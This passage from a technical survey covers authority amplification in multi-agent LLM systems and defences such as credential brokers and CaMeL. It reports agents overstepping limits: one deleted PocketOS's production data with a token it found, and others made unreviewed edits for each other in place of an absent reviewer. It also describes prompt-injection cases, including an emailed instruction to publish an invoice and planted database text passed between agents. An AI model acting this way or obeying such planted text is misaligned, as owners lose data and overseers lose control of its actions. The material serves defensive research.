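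An agent can also write to a file that a more privileged agent obeys. For example, a note-taking agent has permission to edit only the team's task list. A deployment agent, which can change the company's live website, reads the list each morning and carries out every task on it. If the note-taking agent adds a line asking for a page to be deleted, the deployment agent acts as a confused deputy and deletes the page. The note-taking agent still has permission to edit only one file, but its authority now extends to the website.

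A shared memory can connect one agent's right to read with another's right to send. For example, a personnel agent can read medical leave records but can't contact anyone outside the company, while a scheduling agent can write to clients but can't read the records. The personnel agent saves a note in the team's memory that Molly will be in hospital on Thursday. The scheduling agent reads the note and tells a client that this is why the meeting has moved. Private information has left the company even though neither agent exceeded its rights.

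### Which gain is rights amplification

All three are accidental amplification, but only the stored credential can be rights amplification in the strict sense.

Let f be the research agent's right to read the folder and w its web connection, and count the repository service as part of the base system. The agent needs f to learn the token and w to present it to the service, which rejects writes without it. So D({f, w}) contains the right to write to the repository, but neither D({f}) nor D({w}) does.

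This depends on the web connection being a separate grant. If every agent has one by default, the folder alone gives the right to write, and the colleague has simply handed over the repository along with the note. The same would be true if the folder were a Hydra C-list containing a real capability. An analyst could find that capability by following the arrows in a Take-Grant graph, but the graph would have no arrow for a token in a text file, because the token looks like any other text.

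The note-taking agent gains no right over the website, just as Bob gained none over the accounts file when Alice read it to him. The agents that share a memory gain no rights either. Together they resemble a program that can read a file and use a network connection, except that each right belongs to a different agent.

### The four conditions

None of the three cases meets all four conditions for designed amplification.

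| Condition | Stored credential | Obeyed file | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit holding | Fails: anyone who reads the folder gets the token | Fails: the right to edit the list was not meant as a right to direct another agent | Fails: both agents have the memory by default |
| Presented object | Fails: the token works at any time on everything it covers | Fails: the writer can name any page | Fails: any saved fact can reach the sender |
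| Stated rights | Fails in practice: the token has a scope, but nobody chose it for this agent | Fails: the only limit is what the other agent may do | Fails: nobody specified a result |
| Listed holders | Fails: anyone can copy the text | Partly met: an auditor can list who may edit the file | Partly met: an auditor can list who may read the memory |

All three fail the requirement of explicit holding, and common agent software makes this failure likely. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) finds that agents keep credentials in environment variables and configuration files, where every subagent and tool process inherits them. A subagent created to summarize a document may therefore hold the same keys as the agent that created it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends instead that agents gain further access only through explicit authorization, not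 by inheriting it from broader permissions.

The partly met entries are also weaker than they look. A list of the agents that may edit the task list leaves out people who can influence the task list through prompt injection in the emails or web pages those agents read. For a shared memory, the auditor also needs to know where each fact came from. *MAP-Graph* (2026) points out that a store that selects records by content alone can't check who may read a record or whether its source was private.

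Proofs that agents can't exceed their limits depend on the same knowledge. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) presents a non-amplification theorem for agents that delegate to one another. The theorem assumes that every protected effect passes through a monitor, that a delegated grant is never stronger than the grant it came from, and that the monitor never underestimates what an agent can do. The last assumption would fail if the monitor didn't account for a forgotten token that an agent could use.

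### Credentials that agents find

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* gives the account of PocketOS's chief executive, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, and used a token it had found in an unrelated part of the company's files. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which were stored in the same volume.

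Crane said his staff had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete volumes. This is a clear failure of stated rights, since Railway's system gave the token a scope that the people who stored it didn't know about. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, puts the outage at 30 hours. When heise reported the case, the company was working from a three-month-old backup and rebuilding what it could from emails and payment records.

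Only one agent was involved, and it shared the files with people, not other agents. But agents now leave credentials in such places themselves. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, the security company Apiiro examined 104,185 public copies of a settings file in which the coding agent Claude Code records approved commands. It found 2,539 secrets, in about 2 percent of the repositories that contained the file. Apiiro also found many secrets in agents' memory files, chat transcripts and handoff notes, which teams of agents share. These figures count publicly exposed credentials and don't show how often another agent used one.

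### Agents that act for one another

Agents can lend each other their authority without a planted instruction. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave pairs of agents separate tasks in a small code repository. Each agent owned certain files, and the system rejected any attempt to edit the other's. An agent that needed a change to the other's file had to ask a reviewer. After two warm-up tasks, the researchers made the reviewer unavailable for the remaining ten. They never told the agents to help each other and gave them no shared reward.

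In 58.8 percent of 400 runs with four recent models, at least one agent made an unreviewed change that the other needed. Every such change was within the permissions of the agent that made it. The agent that benefited gained authority over a file it couldn't edit itself, as the note-taking agent did over the website. Here, though, the agent that made the change usually had more privilege than the other only over that file.

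In some tasks, the obvious change would break the work of an absent team, although a safe alternative always existed. Of the favours that agents did on those tasks, 43.7 percent caused such harm. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost never did harm, while Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in up to about three-quarters of these favours. The overall rate of 58.8 percent shouldn't be read as an estimate for ordinary teams, whose reviewers are presumably available more often.

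Restricting one agent may also achieve little if it can delegate to others. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) checked which of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file or reading a credential, coding agents could bring about under different settings. OpenCode's planning mode stops the main agent from using the ordinary file editor, but the same 537 outcomes were possible as in normal mode, because the agent could still run shell commands or delegate the edit to another agent. The shell was usually enough without delegation. In Gemini CLI's planning mode, which removes the shell, only 76 outcomes were possible.

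Chen and colleagues distinguish between adding an agent whose consent the others need and adding one that can act alone. In their measurements, agents started by OpenAI's Codex had the same authority as the agent that started them. Adding agents this way does not increase the number that must agree to an action.

Agents may also share a resource that nobody set up for them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned shared board, which gave them a way to coordinate.

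In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), Liu, Guo and colleagues compared single agents with teams on a benchmark of 210 tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare. They recorded every tool call and resource access, then scored how well the agents kept to their limits, with 1 meaning no violations. Single agents scored 0.91 for tools and 0.85 for resources, while teams scored 0.64 and 0.63. They attribute the difference to shared resources and communication between agents. That is plausible, but teams also took more steps and had more complicated permissions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

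### Private facts in a common memory

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives an example of a research group whose agent saves useful methods in a shared playbook. When one scientist asks what the group is doing, the agent may summarize the playbook and reveal a colleague's unpublished work. The paper calls the problem structural, because the agent saves whatever improves its performance and has no way to mark what is safe to share.

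*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of exposure in 265 invented workplace scenarios. It labelled each fact by who could properly see it and whether the task required it. In one set of runs, each user had a separate agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol. When the agents had no memory, 14.9 to 28.0 percent of the facts meant to be hidden from a user reached that user's agent, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. When the agents had both private memories and a shared one, the range rose to 35.6 to 50.0 percent.

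Once the agents had the memory, their messages contained fewer inappropriate facts, which could look like an improvement to someone who checked only the messages. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the violations had mostly moved to the memory, because agents now read there what they would otherwise have asked for.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found a similar pattern with older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across 1,000 scenarios, teams revealed private data in 27.2 percent of their final answers, compared with 43.2 percent for single agents. But the teams' shared memories contained data they shouldn't have in 46.7 percent of runs, and counting messages as well brought the total to 68.9 percent. These totals measure exposure rather than harm, because *AgentLeak* counts a fact as leaked if it reaches another agent that doesn't need it, even if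 no person sees it.

### The cost of keeping agents apart

Sharing less would reduce accidental amplification, but it would also remove much of what makes a team useful. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, reports that early teams with separate memories often duplicated work, lost context and spent much effort on messages. Shared memories gave agents a common basis for planning and handing over tasks, though simple versions lacked access control based on roles or permissions.

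Gupta and colleagues' results put a price on separation. They compared one agent that could see everything with a team in which each agent saw only its own user's data and had to ask the others for the rest. Averaging their figures for eight models gives:

| | One agent with all data | Separate agents without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate facts used or passed on | 36.8% | 19.0% |
| Necessary facts gathered | 96% | 57% |
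| Correct decisions | 72% | 53% |

Separation roughly halved the inappropriate use of facts, but the agents also missed many facts they needed. With GPT-5.6 Sol, adding the common memory recovered between 14.2 and 24.9 percentage points of the necessary facts, but it also led to the greater exposure described above. The researchers designed every scenario so that agents could solve it without a violation, so the trade-off came from the agents' poor judgement about what to share, not from the tasks.

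Sharing more doesn't always improve the agents' work, either. *CoMemBench* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 800 workflows in which some agents needed others' results, and inserted a result that was out of date, unverified or meant for someone else. Giving agents broader context made it easier for them to get the information they needed, but could also let the wrong information change their work.

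Separation seemed to do even more harm in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, but the result is weak evidence of how it would affect a team with a working reviewer. When they removed the channel that a pair of GPT-6 Luna agents shared, unreviewed favours fell from 86 to 20 percent of tasks, and the success rate of the agents that needed help fell by the same amount. Because the reviewer was unavailable, those agents could succeed almost only by going around the review, so most of the lost successes had depended on the behaviour that the rules were supposed to prevent.

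The same experiment suggests that narrower limits can work without cutting off communication. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer left the favour rate at 61 percent, because helpers read the requests on the shared channel and volunteered. Telling them to edit only what their own task required reduced it to zero, although the models happened to follow this instruction and the system did not enforce it. In separate runs consisting only of trap tasks, showing agents which earlier change had broken another team's work cut the share of harmful favours from 43.9 to 20.7 percent, while the agents helped each other slightly more often.

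Another approach keeps the shared resource but checks who has influenced each action. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) allows an action only if everyone who influenced it would have permission to take it. If each agent counts as a separate party, a line from the note-taking agent couldn't lead the deployment agent to delete a page, and the scheduling agent couldn't pass on a fact that came from the personnel agent. Like Gallo's rule, this would block some harmless work, such as a request to publish a page that Sandy had dictated to the note-taking agent. The paper's proof assumes an accurate record of every input that influenced the model, which a shared memory can support only if it keeps the source of each fact.

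## Sealed credential handles for language-model agents

A sealed credential handle is a token that an agent can hold and pass on but not open. Only a broker, a trusted program outside the model, can turn it into a working credential. To call an outside service, the agent gives the broker its request and the handle, and the broker attaches the real credential and forwards the request. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data had found a working credential in a file. If the file had contained a handle, the agent could have used it only through the broker, under the broker's rules.

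The design is meant to keep credentials out of text. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe how a key pasted into an agent's prompt is copied into the conversation history, logs, stored memories, generated code and error messages. A prompt injection or an ordinary mistake can later expose any of these copies.

### One request from start to finish

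Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a prototype broker that handles a request as follows:

1. **Registration.** The agent's software connects to the broker, which starts a session. The broker learns which process it is dealing with from the operating system, so the process can't pretend to be another.
2. **Issue.** The agent asks for a handle, naming the secret it needs and what it wants to do. The broker's policy may grant this, refuse it or require a person's approval.
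3. **Use.** The agent makes a tool call with the handle and the content of its request. A sequence number, a timestamp and a random number used only once prevent anyone from replaying a recorded call.
4. **Checks.** The broker confirms that the handle belongs to this session, has not expired and has uses left. It then checks the destination, the operation and the format of the content, and rejects any credential the agent tries to supply itself.
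5. **Injection.** The broker adds the real credential and sends the request.
6. **Filtering.** It removes credentials from the service's reply before returning the reply to the agent.
7. **Logging.** It records the request and its decision, without the secret, in a log that reveals later tampering.

Filtering is necessary because a service may repeat parts of a request in its reply, for instance in an error message. A filter that searches for the exact credential could still miss an encoded copy.

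### A handle for opening issues

Suppose Sandy's mail agent reads bug reports and opens issues, which are entries in a software project's list of problems, on the code-hosting site GitHub. Her company's GitHub token can change or delete any of its repositories. The broker keeps that token and gives the agent a handle with this rule:

```
session    Sandy's mail agent, session 31
secret     the company's GitHub token
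method     POST (create something)
host       api.github.com
path       /repos/mailco/mailbox/issues
content    a title and a description, nothing else
expires    after one hour or 20 uses
```

The broker would decide four requests like this:

| Request | Session | Destination | Operation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mail agent opens an issue in the mailbox repository | Correct | Correct | Correct | Allowed |
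| The mail agent sends the same request to evil.example | Correct | Wrong | Not checked | Refused |
| A research agent presents a copy of the handle | Wrong | Not checked | Not checked | Refused |
| The mail agent tries to delete the repository | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Refused |

The broker must check the destination before it adds the token, because any server that receives the request can read the token. The token itself would allow the deletion, so the broker's rule is stricter than GitHub's.

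Whether the broker can refuse a copied handle depends on how it distinguishes agents. CapSeal distinguishes them by process, so two subagents in the same process could presumably use each other's handles.

To have a subagent open an issue, the mail agent needs the broker to make a new handle for that subagent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that does this, written in about 160 lines of Python. Whenever an agent delegates, the broker exchanges the agent's token for one that has no more rights and works only for the recipient. This allows attenuation, although the agent has to request the weaker token from the broker. The broker blocked stolen tokens and three other kinds of attack that succeeded against a default setup. The same researchers wrote the attacks and the broker, so the tests show that its checks work as intended, but not how it would fare against an outside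 attacker.

### A table or a public key

The broker can make a handle by generating a long random string and storing the secret and its rule under that string in a table. Alternatively, it can put the secret in the handle itself, encrypted so that only the broker can read it.

The hosting company Fly.io took the second approach with Tokenizer, which it built for its own web application, not for AI agents. *Tokenized Tokens* describes Tokenizer as a proxy, a program that forwards web requests. Tokenizer has a private key, and anyone can encrypt a secret with the matching public key. The application stores the encrypted secret and attaches it to a request. Tokenizer decrypts the secret, inserts it into the request and forwards the result. As with Morris's access keys, anyone can seal a secret, but only Tokenizer can unseal it.

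An attacker who took over the application could use Tokenizer to send a secret to the attacker's own server, so Fly.io's engineers let each secret have a list of permitted hosts. The list has to be inside the encrypted package, where the application can't change it.

| | Random reference | Encrypted secret |
|---|---|---|
| What the broker stores | Every secret and its rule | One private key |
| Who can make a handle | The broker | Anyone with the public key |
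| How to cancel one handle | Delete its entry | Keep a list of cancelled handles, or replace the secret at the service |
| How to limit the number of uses | Update the entry | Keep a count somewhere else |
| What a thief gets from the broker | Every secret | A key that opens any handle the thief can find |

*Building a stateless API proxy* favours putting the information in the token because a database costs money, takes work to maintain and delays every request. But a broker that limits uses or cancels individual handles needs some storage anyway.

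A broker that keeps a table of secrets always has access to all of them, like the mailbox manager with a private table. Tokenizer can't use a secret until someone presents it in encrypted form. Decrypting the secret is rights amplification, because neither the private key nor the encrypted secret gives access alone.

Public sealing creates a different risk. Mallory could encrypt a token for her own storage account and trick Sandy's agent into using the resulting handle. The broker would accept it, and the agent would upload Sandy's files to Mallory's account. A broker for agents should therefore also check who made a handle.

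The application could also copy a secret before anyone seals it. Fly.io's companion program, SSOkenizer, handles logins through services such as Google and encrypts the resulting token before passing it to the application, so the application never has the usable token.

### What agent platforms do now

Anthropic uses a broker for git, the program that tracks changes to code, in the online version of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025), each session runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that never contains the user's real git credentials. Inside the sandbox, git logs in to a proxy with a limited credential made for this purpose. The proxy checks that credential and the content of the request, for example that git is sending changes only to the permitted branch. It then attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

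On a user's own computer, Claude Code offers a more general substitute called masking. According to Anthropic's documentation, commands in the sandbox receive a placeholder instead of the credential, and the placeholder changes each session. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real value in requests to hosts the user has allowed. The proxy must decrypt web traffic to do this. If the user hasn't enabled decryption, the placeholder reaches the service unchanged and the login fails, but the credential doesn't leak.

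Only the user or an administrator can turn masking on. Claude Code ignores masking instructions in a repository's settings, because a hostile project could otherwise have the proxy send it the user's token.

Masking limits where a credential goes but not what a command does with it there, so it is weaker than the git proxy. Users also have to set it up carefully:

- The sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. Claude's file-reading tool and local MCP servers run outside it.
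- Sandboxed commands can read credential files unless the user protects them, because no list of protected files comes with the software.
- If the user names no hosts for a credential, the proxy will send it to every host that commands may reach.
- If the user masks part of a file with a search pattern that finds nothing, commands on Linux can by default read the real file.

Anthropic also suggests that developers keep other API keys in a proxy outside the agent's environment. Corvic, a company that sells such a system, gives an agent's code only the names of connectors, which are configured links to outside services. Corvic's vault adds a connector's credential to requests for the host registered with that connector.

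capOS's *Proposal* separates the model from authority more completely. The model has no capabilities of its own. A shell, the program that runs commands for the user, holds them and carries out the model's tool calls. Each tool can run automatically, ask the user, require stronger authentication or be unavailable. A broker may narrow a request for access but never widen it. Much of this is still a design, but it applies the same rule to every capability, not just to passwords for web services.

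### A handle is still text

Unlike a capability in a C-list, a handle is part of the model's text, so the model can repeat it in an email or save it in a shared file. A long random handle is hard to guess, but if nothing else protects it, anyone who reads it can use it, as with an ordinary API key. A stolen handle does less damage than a stolen API key because it works only through the broker and within the handle's rule.

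A broker can avoid relying on secrecy by accepting a handle only in the right context. Corvic's connector names, for example, don't need to be secret because each sandbox can use only the connectors granted to it. They resemble positions in a C-list, which are useless to a program with a different list.

The analogy with sealing is therefore only partly right. Fred can pass his sealed mailbox reference to a colleague, and it will still work. If a credential handle works in only one session, its security comes from the broker's ability to recognize that session, and the handle only selects one of the session's permissions. A stolen copy is useless in any other session, but agents also need a new handle from the broker to share access. The broker's log could then show who shared access with whom, as Horton's does.

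### Tests for leaked credentials

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave agents their credentials directly. In tests with prompts designed to extract an API key, both of those systems leaked the key in every trial, while CapSeal never did. No system leaked a key for SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines, so the SSH tests showed no benefit from CapSeal. All three systems completed every legitimate task.

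CapSeal added a median delay of 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. The researchers used fixed prompts and scripted the trials, so the leakage rate of 100 percent is not an estimate of how often agents reveal keys in ordinary use.

Kenney and colleagues at Corvic ran 16 checks on the company's vault in September 2026. Code in the sandbox couldn't find a credential in its environment variables, in the usual files or in the headers of its own requests, but it could still use GitHub through the vault. It also contacted three services that send back whatever they receive, and none returned a credential. OpenAI's server rejected a request because it contained no login.

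The vault passed every check, but Kenney and colleagues describe the study as small and say it isn't a certification. They didn't test redirects, in which an approved host sends a request on to another address. One connector failed because the vault put its key in a header when the service required it elsewhere in the request. The key didn't leak, but the failure shows that a broker has to follow each service's login rules.

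### Misusing a credential without seeing it

The main objection to handles is that a misled agent can still use a credential it can't read. Suppose the mailbox repository is public, and Mallory emails Sandy's agent an instruction to open an issue containing the latest invoice. The session, destination and operation are all correct, so the broker attaches the GitHub token to the agent's request, and the agent publishes the invoice. Mallory has used the agent as a confused deputy, without needing the token.

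Kenney and colleagues accept this objection. They scored risks from 1 to 25 before and after adding a vault, using their own judgement rather than measurements:

| Risk | Without vault | With vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Planted text misleads the agent | 25 | 12 |
| A connector has too much power | 20 | 15 |

Jin and colleagues also tried to make agents use credentials on forbidden hosts or for forbidden commands, but no attempt succeeded even in the systems without a broker, so their results don't settle how much a broker like CapSeal reduces misuse. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar proxy for agents in healthcare and says that an attacker who takes over an agent gets access to the proxy but not to the keys.

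Narrow scope limits what a misled agent can do. PocketOS's staff thought their token could only manage web domains. A broker that enforced that limit would have refused to delete a storage volume, even though the token allowed it. But a broker that checks only the host lets the agent use all the credential's powers on that host. This is why Kenney and colleagues think a vault does so little about connectors with too much power.

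**Bound arguments** are values the broker fixes in advance. Sandy's handle has a fixed repository, so Mallory can't choose another, but she can still influence the description. The broker could limit the description's length or require a form, but a useful bug report has to contain something nobody knew beforehand.

Sandy could stop the invoice by reviewing each issue before the agent publishes it. Kenney and colleagues recommend human approval for actions such as deleting data, publishing material and changing privileges. But frequent requests make people careless, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In Anthropic's own use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. Limits that make most actions safe can therefore help people pay attention to the rest.

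The person also has to see what the agent will do. capOS separates a plan's readable summary from its structured steps, and its broker uses only the steps to decide what to allow. A misled agent could write a harmless-sounding summary for a harmful plan, so an approval screen should show the steps too. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes that people sign limited mandates in advance and approve individual actions, with a record connecting each action to the person who authorized it.

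### Tracking where values came from

A broker can also refuse the invoice if it has a record of where the text came from and who may read it. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps this record for every value an agent handles. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains CaMeL's two-model design. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools.

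If Sandy asks for an issue about the bug in Molly's latest email, the privileged model might write:

```
mail = read_mail(sender="Molly")
bug  = extract("the bug Molly reports", mail)   # quarantined model
open_issue(repo="mailbox", description=bug)
```

The privileged model writes this program without seeing the email. The variable `bug` works a little like a handle, because the model can decide where the text goes without reading it. An instruction hidden in the email could change what `bug` contains but couldn't add a step to the program.

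An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they describe data and don't give a program access to anything. A policy can inspect the labels before each tool call. If only Sandy and Molly may read an email, a policy can stop the agent from copying the email's text into a public issue.

This avoids a problem with provenance labels for ordinary agents, which is that any text the model has read may have influenced everything it writes. But Sandy may want to publish the bug report, so someone still has to decide which private text the agent is allowed to release.

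In AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the results of agents' tools, few or no attacks on CaMeL have succeeded, but reports differ on how well it performs ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of the released code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks while maintaining comparable task performance. The setup may explain part of this difference, because CaMeL's planner needs the format of each tool's results in advance. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that filter text or adjust prompts.

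### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. The researchers also planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the information to an outside address.

The instruction didn't affect the agent that read the database or the one coordinating the work. But the coordinator then included the summary in its message to a third agent, whose job was to send notifications. That agent's privileged model treated the whole message as a trusted request and added a step that sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

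Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels as it moves between agents. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo for teams, with 949 attacks per model in each setup:

| Successful attacks | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
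| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85.

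Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without policies on who may read data, so the results measure how well the design keeps planted text from changing an agent's plan. They don't measure how well it prevents an agent from publishing a private invoice as part of a valid plan.

CaMeLoT, another successor to CaMeL, checks a plan before any tool runs. It searches the plan's possible paths for a violation, such as disconnecting a computer without approval, and returns the faulty path to the planner so it can try again. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer, where the planner has to anticipate what may appear on screen. Its plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Untrusted text can't add steps to these plans, but it can influence which branch is taken, so longer plans may give an attacker more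 choices.
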